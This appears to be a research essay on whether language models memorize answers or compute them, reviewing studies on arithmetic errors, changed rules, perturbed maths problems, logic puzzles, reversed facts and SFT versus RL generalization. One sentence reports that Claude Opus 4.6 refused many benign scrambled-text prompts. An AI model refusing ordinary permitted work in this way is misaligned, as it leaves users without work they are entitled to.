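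However, a chain of thought that grows with the problem does not show that the model is computing. Palod and Stechly (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained transformers to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search algorithm, so they knew how many steps each maze needed. On unfamiliar mazes, the length of the model's output was only loosely related to this number, and mostly when the maze resembled those in training. In a similar experiment, *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found a correlation of just 0.02 between the two on unfamiliar mazes. This is a problem for a diagnosis based on familiar inputs, where recalled solutions can look most like computation.

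Constant compute isn't good evidence of retrieval either, because a model that answers without a chain of thought uses the same number of layers for every sum, whether it computes the answer or retrieves it. Compute also depends on difficulty. *GIM* (2026) found that token use rises roughly exponentially with question difficulty in nearly all the models it tested.

Errors can be more informative. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models to add random numbers of up to 100 digits. Two kinds of mistake explained 88 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 63 percent of GPT-5's. In one, the model lined up the numbers wrongly. In the other, it carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. These carrying errors looked like independent slips. If each close case goes wrong with probability *p*, then

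P(no carrying error) = (1 − p)ⁿ

for a sum with *n* close cases, so longer sums go wrong more often, as they do for a learner who carries correctly but sometimes slips.

A table of whole sums would not produce this pattern, but a heuristic might. These models write the leftmost digit first, so they must anticipate carries from the right. A rule based on only the next column or two would often go wrong in the same close cases. Other patterns come from how the model reads numbers. GPT-5 groups digits in threes and is more accurate when the number of digits is a multiple of three, which someone might mistake for memory of particular lengths.

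Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found a task in which frequency and difficulty pull in opposite directions. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, where people use it to hide spoilers, but it is also the hardest to decode step by step. (A shift of 25 is easy, because moving one more letter forward completes the circle.)

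A model that gets each one-letter step right 98 percent of the time would decode 87 percent of seven-letter words with a shift of 25, but only 18 percent with a shift of 12 and 16 percent with a shift of 13. A model that had memorized the common cipher should do unusually well at 13. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed both patterns, with accuracy generally falling as the number of steps grew but jumping at 13. They also did better when the answer was a common word, so the plausibility of the output was a third influence.

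### A test with predictions fixed in advance

Each kind of evidence can be wrong in both directions:

| Evidence | Computation can look like retrieval | Retrieval can look like computation |
|---|---|---|
| Training frequency | Common problems are easier to compute | The corpus has the answer in words that the search misses |
| Influence of documents | A page that teaches the method also contains the answer | Many pages repeat the fact, so no single page matters much |
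| Interventions | A specialised mechanism serves few inputs | A memorized answer reuses steps from a computation |
| Cost | The model computes without writing any steps | The model recites a long solution |
| Errors | The way a model reads numbers favours some lengths | A stored wrong answer preserves an earlier slip |

Combining several kinds of evidence should therefore be safer than relying on one. Researchers should also decide beforehand what results would count against their claim. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked for the intermediate result a + b inside a model that was calculating a + b − c. In one of its two studies, a different combination of the numbers matched the model's state slightly better than a + b did, which weakened the paper's claim under a rule fixed before the check.

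A test of whether retrieval predicts failure could apply the same discipline to arithmetic:

1. Choose a model with searchable training data and several hundred problems that it reliably solves. Include common problems that are hard and rare ones that are easy.
2. Estimate the probability that the model retrieves each answer, using at least two kinds of evidence. Check the methods first on small networks trained to memorize known exceptions. Then fix the estimates.
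3. Use a separate pilot set to measure how each kind of shift affects retrieved and computed answers, and register a prediction for every remaining problem.
4. Fit a baseline to the same pilot set that knows only how difficult each problem is.
5. Test the remaining problems under each shift and see which set of predictions is closer.

For example, suppose half the problems seem to be retrieved and half computed, and the two halves are equally difficult. The registered predictions might look like this:

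| Shift | Retrieved | Computed | Baseline for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | 75% | 90% | 82.5% |
| One number changed | 30% | 85% | 57.5% |
| Longer numbers | 5% | 60% | 32.5% |
| Same problem in a different situation | 85% | 91% | 88% |
| Changed rule that the prompt doesn't mention | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If accuracy after changing one number were 35 percent in one group and 80 percent in the other, the forecast based on the diagnosis would be off by 5 points for each group and the baseline by 22.5. If it were 56 and 60 percent, the forecast based on the diagnosis would be off by about 25 points and the baseline by about 2, so knowing the supposed strategy would have made the forecast worse. The last row is a control, because neither strategy helps when the rule changes without notice. A difference between the groups there would suggest that they differ in something other than strategy.

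Researchers would need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model, because stored answers make hard problems look easy. They could count the steps in each problem or use other models' error rates. Those models probably learned from much of the same text, so their error rates would partly reflect how common each problem is, which would make the baseline harder to beat.

A failed prediction could mean that the diagnosis was right but the model fell back on computation. The type of error would help distinguish these cases. A model that still retrieves after a number has changed should often give the old answer, whereas one that has switched to computation should mostly be right or make small errors. Researchers should also present the shifted problems both on their own and mixed with familiar ones, because new problems could change the strategy the test is meant to measure, as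 they can with people.

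## Does reliance on retrieval predict where capabilities fail?

If a model answers familiar questions by retrieval, it should fail when a question changes in a way that its stored answers don't cover. The best-known tests of this prediction, from 2023 and 2024, found some dramatic failures. Newer models have overcome many of them, and retrieval explains only some of those that remain.

### Changing the rule

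Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, created "counterfactual tasks" by changing one condition in each of 11 tasks that language models do well. The prompt states the new condition, and the general method stays the same. For example, one task changes addition from base 10 to base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine. In 36 + 47, the last digits add up to thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so the answer is 84 instead of 83.

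A model might fail such a task only because it misunderstood the new condition. Wu and colleagues therefore asked an easier question as well, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got at least 90 percent of these easier questions right in each of the tasks below, but it did much worse on the tasks themselves, even when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Usual condition | Changed condition | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, changed |
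|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98% | 39% |
| Working out what a program does | Lists start at position 0 | Lists start at position 1 | 74% | 25% |
| Judging logical arguments | Mostly true premises | Premises that defy common sense | 99% | 83% |
| Completing a set in a card game | Normal rules | One rule reversed | 100% | 61% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% (guessing gives 50%) |

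Exposure during training mattered. GPT-4 scored 60 percent in base 8 and 74 percent in base 16, both of which programmers often use. It scored 39 percent in base 9 and 57 percent in base 11, which are closer to base 10 but much rarer.

This doesn't mean that GPT-4 had stored whole sums. Wu and colleagues report that when the numbers grew from two digits to four, accuracy fell only from 98 to 83 percent in base 10, but from 39 to 15 percent in base 9. They attribute this to memorization, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so well-practised steps are a likelier explanation than stored answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, looks up the last digits of one-digit sums. Its method works for many base-10 sums that were not in its training data, but it would go wrong in base 9, where 6 + 7 ends in 4 and not 3. A failure under a changed rule shows that some part of the method depends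 on the old rule, but that part could be either a stored answer or one step of a computation.

GPT-4 could also do better in base 9 than its first score. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 39 to 88 percent, which it could not have reached by recalling stored base-10 answers. Newer models needed less help. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, solved every problem in an experiment with other number bases.

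Repeated attempts at the same problem can separate a missing procedure from an unreliable one. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives models 32 attempts at each problem in base 7 and base 10. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will fail all 32 only about 3 percent of the time, so 32 failures are much better evidence of a missing procedure than a single failure.

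Contradicting a stored fact can still lower a model's accuracy. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) asked models to answer questions from tables, some of which contained false versions of well-known facts. The false tables did not lower GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy when it only had to read one cell. They lowered it by 10 percentage points on harder questions that combined information from several places, and by 19 points on the hardest questions, from 77 to 58 percent.

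The model could evidently follow a false table, so the problem arose somewhere in the longer reasoning. Russin and colleagues saw how this can happen when Qwen2.5-32B inserted a true fact about Texas into a chain of premises that contradicted it. To predict a model's errors, we therefore need to know both whether it has stored the real facts and at how many steps it could use them instead of the premises.

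### Changing the names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from the GSM8K school maths test into templates, then made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A model that had memorized the public originals should do worse on the new versions. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the originals than on a typical new set. Changing only the names made little difference to scores, but changing the numbers lowered them more. For some models, including GPT-4o, the overall drop was negligible.

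They also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered accuracy by up to 65 percent. Accuracy generally didn't recover when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

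Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. The kiwi mistake looks to me more like the result of a heuristic than of copying a solution.

 In school problems nearly every number matters, so a solver that finds a use for each one will usually be right.

Some of the evidence was also weaker than it seemed. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 new sets differed by more than 12 points, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragility, but chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each problem and its errors are independent, its scores on sets of 100 problems will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart.

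Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant difference between the original problems and the new versions. The new versions contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought the range was about the same. Controlling for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models.

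The remaining failures had several likely causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests that its arithmetic was weak. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the prompt had it list the quantities before solving the problem. Patterns learned in training seemed to be the best explanation for only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. All these models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and a test with 100 templates could miss a small effect, so the reanalysis doesn't rule out some memorization in the others.

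Stronger models cope better with such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) made seven kinds of graded change to the same 100 problems and found that changes in format and wording had little effect on the stronger models. But these models did badly on questions with impossible premises, which they should have declined to answer. Such a question resembles a solvable problem in almost every way, much as 24 # 36 resembles 24 × 36.

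Even a large drop after a change of wording may have little to do with retrieval. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. They reversed the words, for example, or wrote the text along a winding path through a grid, and told the model how to undo the change. Average accuracy fell by 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47 percent for Qwen3-30B and 53 percent for Nemotron-7B. (Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52 percent, mostly because it refused to process many of the prompts.)

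The correct answers stayed the same, so a model that had memorized them could still have given them once it had decoded the text. The open models' main difficulty seems to have been reading the scrambled text, particularly when the scrambling broke words into single characters. Passing or failing this test therefore doesn't show whether a model retrieves its answers or computes them.

### Memorizing puzzles while learning to solve them

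Knights and Knaves puzzles allow a closer look, because a computer can generate any number of them and change one slightly without making it much harder. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ana says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knaves". A knight could not call himself a knave, so Ben is a knave. His statement is therefore false, so Ana must be a knight. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", then Ben is the knight and Ana is the knave.

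Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles with two to eight people. They then made small changes to the training puzzles and calculated a memorization score:

score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change)

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 40 of those 90 after a change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5.

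The score counts every failure after a change as memorization, which could make the reasoning circular. A model that solved a random 70 percent of puzzles, changed or not, would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 without having memorized any. But random failures at a constant rate cannot produce a score above 0.25. The fine-tuned models scored around 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people, and they generally scored higher on training puzzles than on unseen ones, which is good evidence that they had memorized many of the training puzzles.

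Yet the same training made the models better at new puzzles. After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52 percent of new eight-person puzzles, up from nearly zero. Guessing each person's role at random would solve about one in 256. Training on puzzles of one size also generally helped with other sizes.

As Llama's training went on, its memorization score rose, but the share of solved puzzles that it failed after a change went down. Both can happen because the score also depends on accuracy:

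| Illustrative model | Training puzzles solved | Share of those failed after a change | Memorization score | Solved both before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 90% | 0.36 | 4% |
| Late in training | 100% | 60% | 0.60 | 40% |

The later model has memorized more but also handles changes to the puzzles much better. A high memorization score therefore doesn't mean that a model will do badly on new puzzles, although it is a sign that accuracy on the training puzzles is misleading.

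Llama improved on new puzzles even when every training answer gave at least one person the wrong role. Memorizing those answers could not have helped directly, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the roles that were right. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every answer was wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

Swapping the definitions, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, reduced accuracy to almost zero. Llama's memorization score for this change was about 0.8. But a model that reasoned carefully with the standard meaning of "knight" would usually fail too. This result therefore resembles the failures in base 9 and is only weak evidence that the model recalled whole puzzles.

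Xie and colleagues also tried to predict which solved puzzles a model would fail once the puzzles were changed. They trained simple classifiers on features such as the words and length of the puzzle, its worked solution or the model's response. The best classifier scored 0.63 (guessing scores 0.5) for GPT-4o-mini trained on answers alone and 0.79 for the same model trained on worked solutions. For Llama, a classifier that used the model's internal state scored 0.70, and one that used the text scored 0.63.

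Xie and colleagues tested the classifiers on held-out puzzles, so these are real forecasts. But they trained the classifiers to predict failure directly, and then labelled the failures as memorization. Some puzzles may simply be easier to get wrong after a change.

### Asking for a fact backwards

Reversed questions are the clearest case of a failure we'd expect from how a model stores information. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts about people. A model that had learned to give a description when given a name could not give the name when given the description. The pattern was similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. However, models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

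Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of learning more systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave models the same new information either through fine-tuning or in the prompt, then tested them on reversals and simple deductions. Models generally drew conclusions more flexibly from information in the prompt, but fine-tuned models could handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Fine-tuning also worked better when the training data included inferences that a model had drawn from the facts in its prompt.

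This comparison comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of storage, because the facts and the questions stay the same. It suggests that the models could reverse a fact, but not one stored in their weights. A model must retrieve a fact before it can reason about it, and it often fails to retrieve the fact when the question is reversed.

### When stored material helps

A fact learned by rote can become easier for a model to retrieve. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) had language models memorize invented facts in a fixed form, as two names with a meaningless symbol between them. For example, "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross" stood for the fact that Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother. After this training, a small Qwen model answered only 36 percent of ordinary questions about the facts correctly.

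The researchers then briefly fine-tuned the model on ordinary questions about some of the facts, which in effect taught it what the symbol meant. In one experiment, it memorized the authors of 100 invented books and then trained on 50 of them with a single wording of the question. Its accuracy with other wordings depended on how thoroughly it had memorized the facts:

| Rounds of rote training | Recall in the memorized form | Accuracy with new wordings after fine-tuning |
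|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

Fine-tuning on a single fact still gave about 75 percent accuracy with new wordings. The model could also answer questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese after fine-tuning only in English. Here more memorization led to better performance on new inputs. The model was still retrieving the answers, but it had learned to reach the same stored fact from many different questions. These tests always gave the name or title that came first in the fact and asked for what followed it, so they don't show that the model could recall the facts in reverse.

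Memorized training examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) explain this in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* with a linear model, which adds up a value for each feature of the input. Suppose one training example combines a common feature worth 2 with a rare one, for a total of 7. Another combines a common feature worth 3 with a different rare one, for a total of 11. A learner that knows the common values and fits both examples exactly must give the rare features values of 5 and 8. It can then predict 13 for an input containing only the two rare features, which it has never seen together.

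Exact fitting also stores any error in the training labels. If the errors have variance σ², Zhou and colleagues show that the expected squared error on a combination of *t* features, each seen once, is at most about σ²t. This bound grows with the number of rare features but stays small if the labels are accurate.

They found something similar in image networks that had to add three handwritten digits. The digit 9 was the rarest in training. A network that processed each digit separately, then combined the results, could handle new combinations containing a 9, while one that processed all three digits as one image did much worse.

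In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues added unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once in training. The network that processed images separately could handle new examples with two of these characters if it had memorized the training data. With strong weight decay, it failed to memorize that data and did significantly worse. Weight decay helps grokking networks replace memorized answers with a rule, but no rule could supply the value of a character that the network had seen only once.

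Memorizing exceptions can also protect a rule, as in the Rules-and-Facts model. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of a penguin, which differs from other birds in many ways. A network that fitted penguins into its general pattern for birds might make worse predictions about other birds.

### How well does the prediction hold?

Language models can do more than repeat reasoning from their training data. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof found with Claude, after a computer had checked every step. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so the model could not have retrieved a finished proof. It may well have retrieved many known results, but it had to combine them into something new.

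Together with the Knights and Knaves results, the proof shows that models can memorize a great deal and still solve new problems. It doesn't refute the older experiments' findings about the models they tested, and a model capable of such work might still make mistakes when a table contradicts a familiar fact. The prediction therefore has to specify which answers and which changes it covers.

Reliance on retrieval predicts failure best for reversed facts, and fairly well when new information contradicts something the model has stored. It is a much less reliable predictor for changed rules, where a model that computes with the old rule may fail in the same way as one that retrieves answers. The evidence for new names and numbers is weak once we allow for chance and harder arithmetic, and failures on scrambled text mostly reflect trouble reading it. For new combinations of familiar parts, the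 prediction can be backwards, because a model that has memorized the parts may do better.

None of these studies measured how much a model relied on retrieval and then used that to predict its failures under a new kind of shift. Wu, Qiu and colleagues expected accuracy to fall if a model's methods were tied to the usual conditions, but they inferred those methods from the drop in accuracy. They also found that models that did better under the usual conditions generally did better under the changed ones, and that easier versions of a task were easier under both. A forecast based on retrieval would have to improve on these simpler predictors.

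A measure of retrieval would probably need to identify what a model retrieves to predict where its capabilities fail, because the size of the stored pieces affects which inputs it can handle. A model that has stored whole sums will fail on a new sum, while one that has stored only one-digit sums can handle the new sum but may fail in another base. Both rely on retrieval, and measuring how much they retrieve would not be enough to predict how each would fail.

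## Do reasoning at length and reinforcement learning make skills carry further?

Written reasoning can help a model answer a question whose answer it hasn't stored, by splitting the question into parts whose answers it has stored. For example, a table of all products of two three-digit numbers would need 810,000 entries, and a model that had learned only some of them would have to guess the rest. The written method needs only the 100 one-digit products, which the model can retrieve more reliably, and a way to keep track of carries and columns. To multiply 347 by 286, it uses nine of those products, starting with 7 × 6 = 42, to get 2,082 + 27,760 + 69,400 = 99,242.

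Writing also lets the model do more computation, because it runs through its layers again for each token and can use its earlier results as input.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how many such steps models can carry out. The prompt contained a dictionary that linked common words to whole numbers, and the models had to look up one word after another and keep a running total. The task required no planning or factual knowledge. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single reply. R1, the version that reasons first, completed over 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100.

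### How errors add up

If each step is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, the chance of getting all *t* steps right is pᵗ. Setting this to one half gives the length at which a model succeeds half the time:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 20 correct steps | Length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
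| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |

Checking changes these figures a lot. If a model that is 99 percent accurate at each step checks its work, catches nine in ten errors and redoes those steps, about one step in 1,000 goes wrong, and its chance of completing 20 steps correctly rises from 82 to 98 percent. Taking the majority of three independent attempts at each step would raise it to over 99 percent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Even a simple rule that accepted the first move to get three votes worked.

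Voting only removes random errors, though. A model that uses base-10 sums on base-9 problems may make the same mistake every time, and the wrong answer will then win the vote.

Errors aren't independent either. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers and found that the more mistakes they put in, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. So pᵗ is too high for a model whose earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes, and too low for one that notices and corrects them.

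### Does imitation memorize while reinforcement learning generalizes?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate examples, while reinforcement learning (RL) trains it with rewards. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a card game and a navigation task. Both methods started from the same 11-billion-parameter Llama model and used equal amounts of computation.

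In the card game, the model has to make 24 from the numbers on four cards. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. At test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, a rule given in the prompt. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through real streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". Other tests changed the images, from black suits to red or from New York to other cities.

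| Change at test | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New direction words, streets as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New direction words, streets as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

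Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning in every row, but the size of the gap varied. With new card values, reinforcement learning added only 3 or 4 points, and the model still failed about 85 percent of the time. Much of the gap in the first four rows exists because supervised fine-tuning made the model worse than it was before.

Reinforcement learning also depended on supervised fine-tuning. Without a first round of it, the model's replies were too disorganized to earn rewards, but if that round went on too long, the model kept applying the old rule even after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning setup also let the model revise its answer after feedback from an automatic checker. The gain on new card values was 0.5 points with one attempt and 6 points with ten, so practice at correcting mistakes may explain part of the advantage.

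### Better demonstrations

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the failure to training prompts that never change. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always named the moves up, down, left and right. When a new prompt renamed them 1, 2, 3 and 4, a fine-tuned Qwen model solved no puzzles.

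Lin and colleagues then kept the new prompt but scored the model's answers by the old names. Scored this way, the model solved 93 percent of the puzzles, close to its 98 percent on familiar prompts. It could still play Sokoban but ignored the new names, because training had never required it to read that part of the prompt.

The remedy was to name the moves with random words in each training example. This fixed the renaming problem but didn't help with harder puzzles, for which the model also needed demonstrations that included the reasoning:

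| Training of the Qwen model | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| With reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| With reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

This is good evidence that imitation can teach a skill that transfers, but weaker evidence that it can replace reinforcement learning, because the demonstrations with reasoning came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The reinforcement-learning runs may also have been poor, since a Llama model solved only 43 percent of familiar Sokoban puzzles after its run.

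Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to another imbalance. In their reinforcement learning, the model made eight attempts at each maths problem, whereas supervised fine-tuning normally uses one solution per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on 12 tasks from other fields. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning on one solution per problem did less well. Supervised fine-tuning caught up when it used as many solutions as reinforcement learning had, about 138,000 including wrong ones. It scored higher than reinforcement learning when 90 percent of the solutions came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10 percent from a larger model.

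Hou and colleagues think the extra solutions help because they include rare methods. In their simplified mathematical model, each problem has *K* possible methods. Supervised fine-tuning transfers well to methods that make up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations. For methods rarer than 1/K, it gives the right answer at most half the time.

Some of the gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may come from the format of the answers, however. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, one fine-tuned model scored 1.1 percent, against 45.7 percent after reinforcement learning. Guessing would give about 10 percent, so the scoring program probably couldn't read most of the fine-tuned model's answers.

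The length of training matters too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was better at maths but worse at some other skills, as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, it was better than the original model at those skills too. With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9 percent on a graduate-level science test, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8 percent. We would expect the opposite if repetition mainly caused memorization.

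The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that results depend on training length, learning rate and the ability of the starting model. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the training data. The slogan therefore seems to describe the effects of narrow demonstrations and short training rather than a general law about the two methods.

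### When a chain of thought stops working

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch so that the researchers would know exactly what was new to the models. The models applied two operations to short strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns ABCD into NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns ABCD into BCDA. In each problem, the model had to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate string.

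In one experiment, training included every pair of operations except rotating the text (moving its first letter to the end) twice. The models got exactly the right answer 100 percent of the time on familiar pairs and 0.01 percent of the time on the missing pair. They wrote the correct intermediate steps for the missing pair but then gave the wrong answer. In another test, models trained only on "change the letters, then rotate" answered "rotate, then change the letters" correctly but wrote the wrong steps. Both orders give the same result, so the procedure they had learned still produced the right answer.

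Other shifts had similar effects. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to reach four. Stray tokens in the prompt also lowered accuracy, especially when they affected the letters or the names of the operations.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a bound on the error:

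error on new inputs ≤ training error + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

where *B* is the largest possible loss and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. If every test input is new, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest loss that can occur. The bound is therefore compatible with perfect performance on new inputs as well as with complete failure.

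The experiments are more informative than the bound, but their training was extremely narrow. A model can fit three combinations of two operations without learning how to combine operations in general. In Raventós and colleagues' regression problems, transformers also failed on new tasks until they had trained on thousands of different ones. The model trained on three combinations generalized quickly once about 15 examples of a missing combination were added per 100,000 training examples. It could not have stored an answer for each string from so few examples, so it had probably already learned most of what it needed.

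### What small models can show about large ones

Small models let researchers control the training data, so they can prove that a kind of failure is possible and find out what causes it. But small models are a poor guide to how common that failure is in a large model, and even the effect of model size can reverse.

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained tiny transformers on one-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest model, with about 1,500 parameters, solved all four. Models with 5,000 to 10 million parameters solved none, although they got every training problem right. The larger models generalized worse here, but Ren and colleagues found the opposite in pretrained models of different sizes that all learned from the same worked solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model improved across many fields, while the one with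 1.7 billion hardly improved and mostly learned to write at length.

The two results are compatible. Barron and White's models were trained only on 196 sums and differences, which a larger model can easily store. Ren and colleagues' models had already learned from a vast amount of text, and the larger one had more knowledge to apply a new procedure to. Barron and White's smallest model hadn't learned general arithmetic either, since it got no additions right when tested with numbers up to 19.

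Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but only after fine-tuning them on the same artificial problems. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that such narrow fine-tuning can itself teach a model to ignore changes in the prompt. A better test would check whether the failures persist when the variety of training tasks increases along with the size of the model.

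### Rewards that brought back memorized answers

In 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5 models better at maths even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same rewards did little for Llama models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the Qwen models had seen the test problems in pretraining.

They gave the models only the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a popular test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B supplied the missing text word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems and answered 53.6 percent correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none word for word and answered 2 percent correctly.

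Wu and colleagues then generated random calculations that could not have been in the training data, and trained the model on sets of 5-step and 10-step calculations. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it did better than its best result from 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

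They attribute the effect of random rewards to a limit in the training method that discourages changes of more than 20 percent in a token's probability. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it about equally in both directions. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. The limit therefore doesn't restrain increases, so random rewards on average strengthen whatever the model was already confident about, which on MATH-500 was often a memorized answer.

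Part of the gain came simply from the Qwen model learning to cope with a chat format, which had greatly lowered its scores. The random calculations are also an imperfect comparison with MATH-500, because besides being new, they contain no words and have long decimal answers. New word problems like those in MATH-500 would make a cleaner comparison. Still, the unfinished problems are strong evidence of memorization. This also affects the studies by Hou and colleagues and Ren and colleagues, which both measured maths gains with Qwen models on MATH-500. Their results in other fields are safer evidence that skills carried over.

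### Computing with a stored procedure

Longer reasoning does move models towards computation, since the steps work for numbers that the model never stored. But a model can retrieve the procedure itself as a whole, and this affects what happens when inputs change:

| What the model retrieves | New numbers | Changed rule, stated in the prompt | New combination of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Fails | Gives the old answer | Fails |
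| A whole procedure | Works | May carry out the old procedure correctly | May use the nearest familiar procedure |
| Single steps, in an order it works out | Works | Works if it changes the affected steps | Can work, with more errors as length grows |

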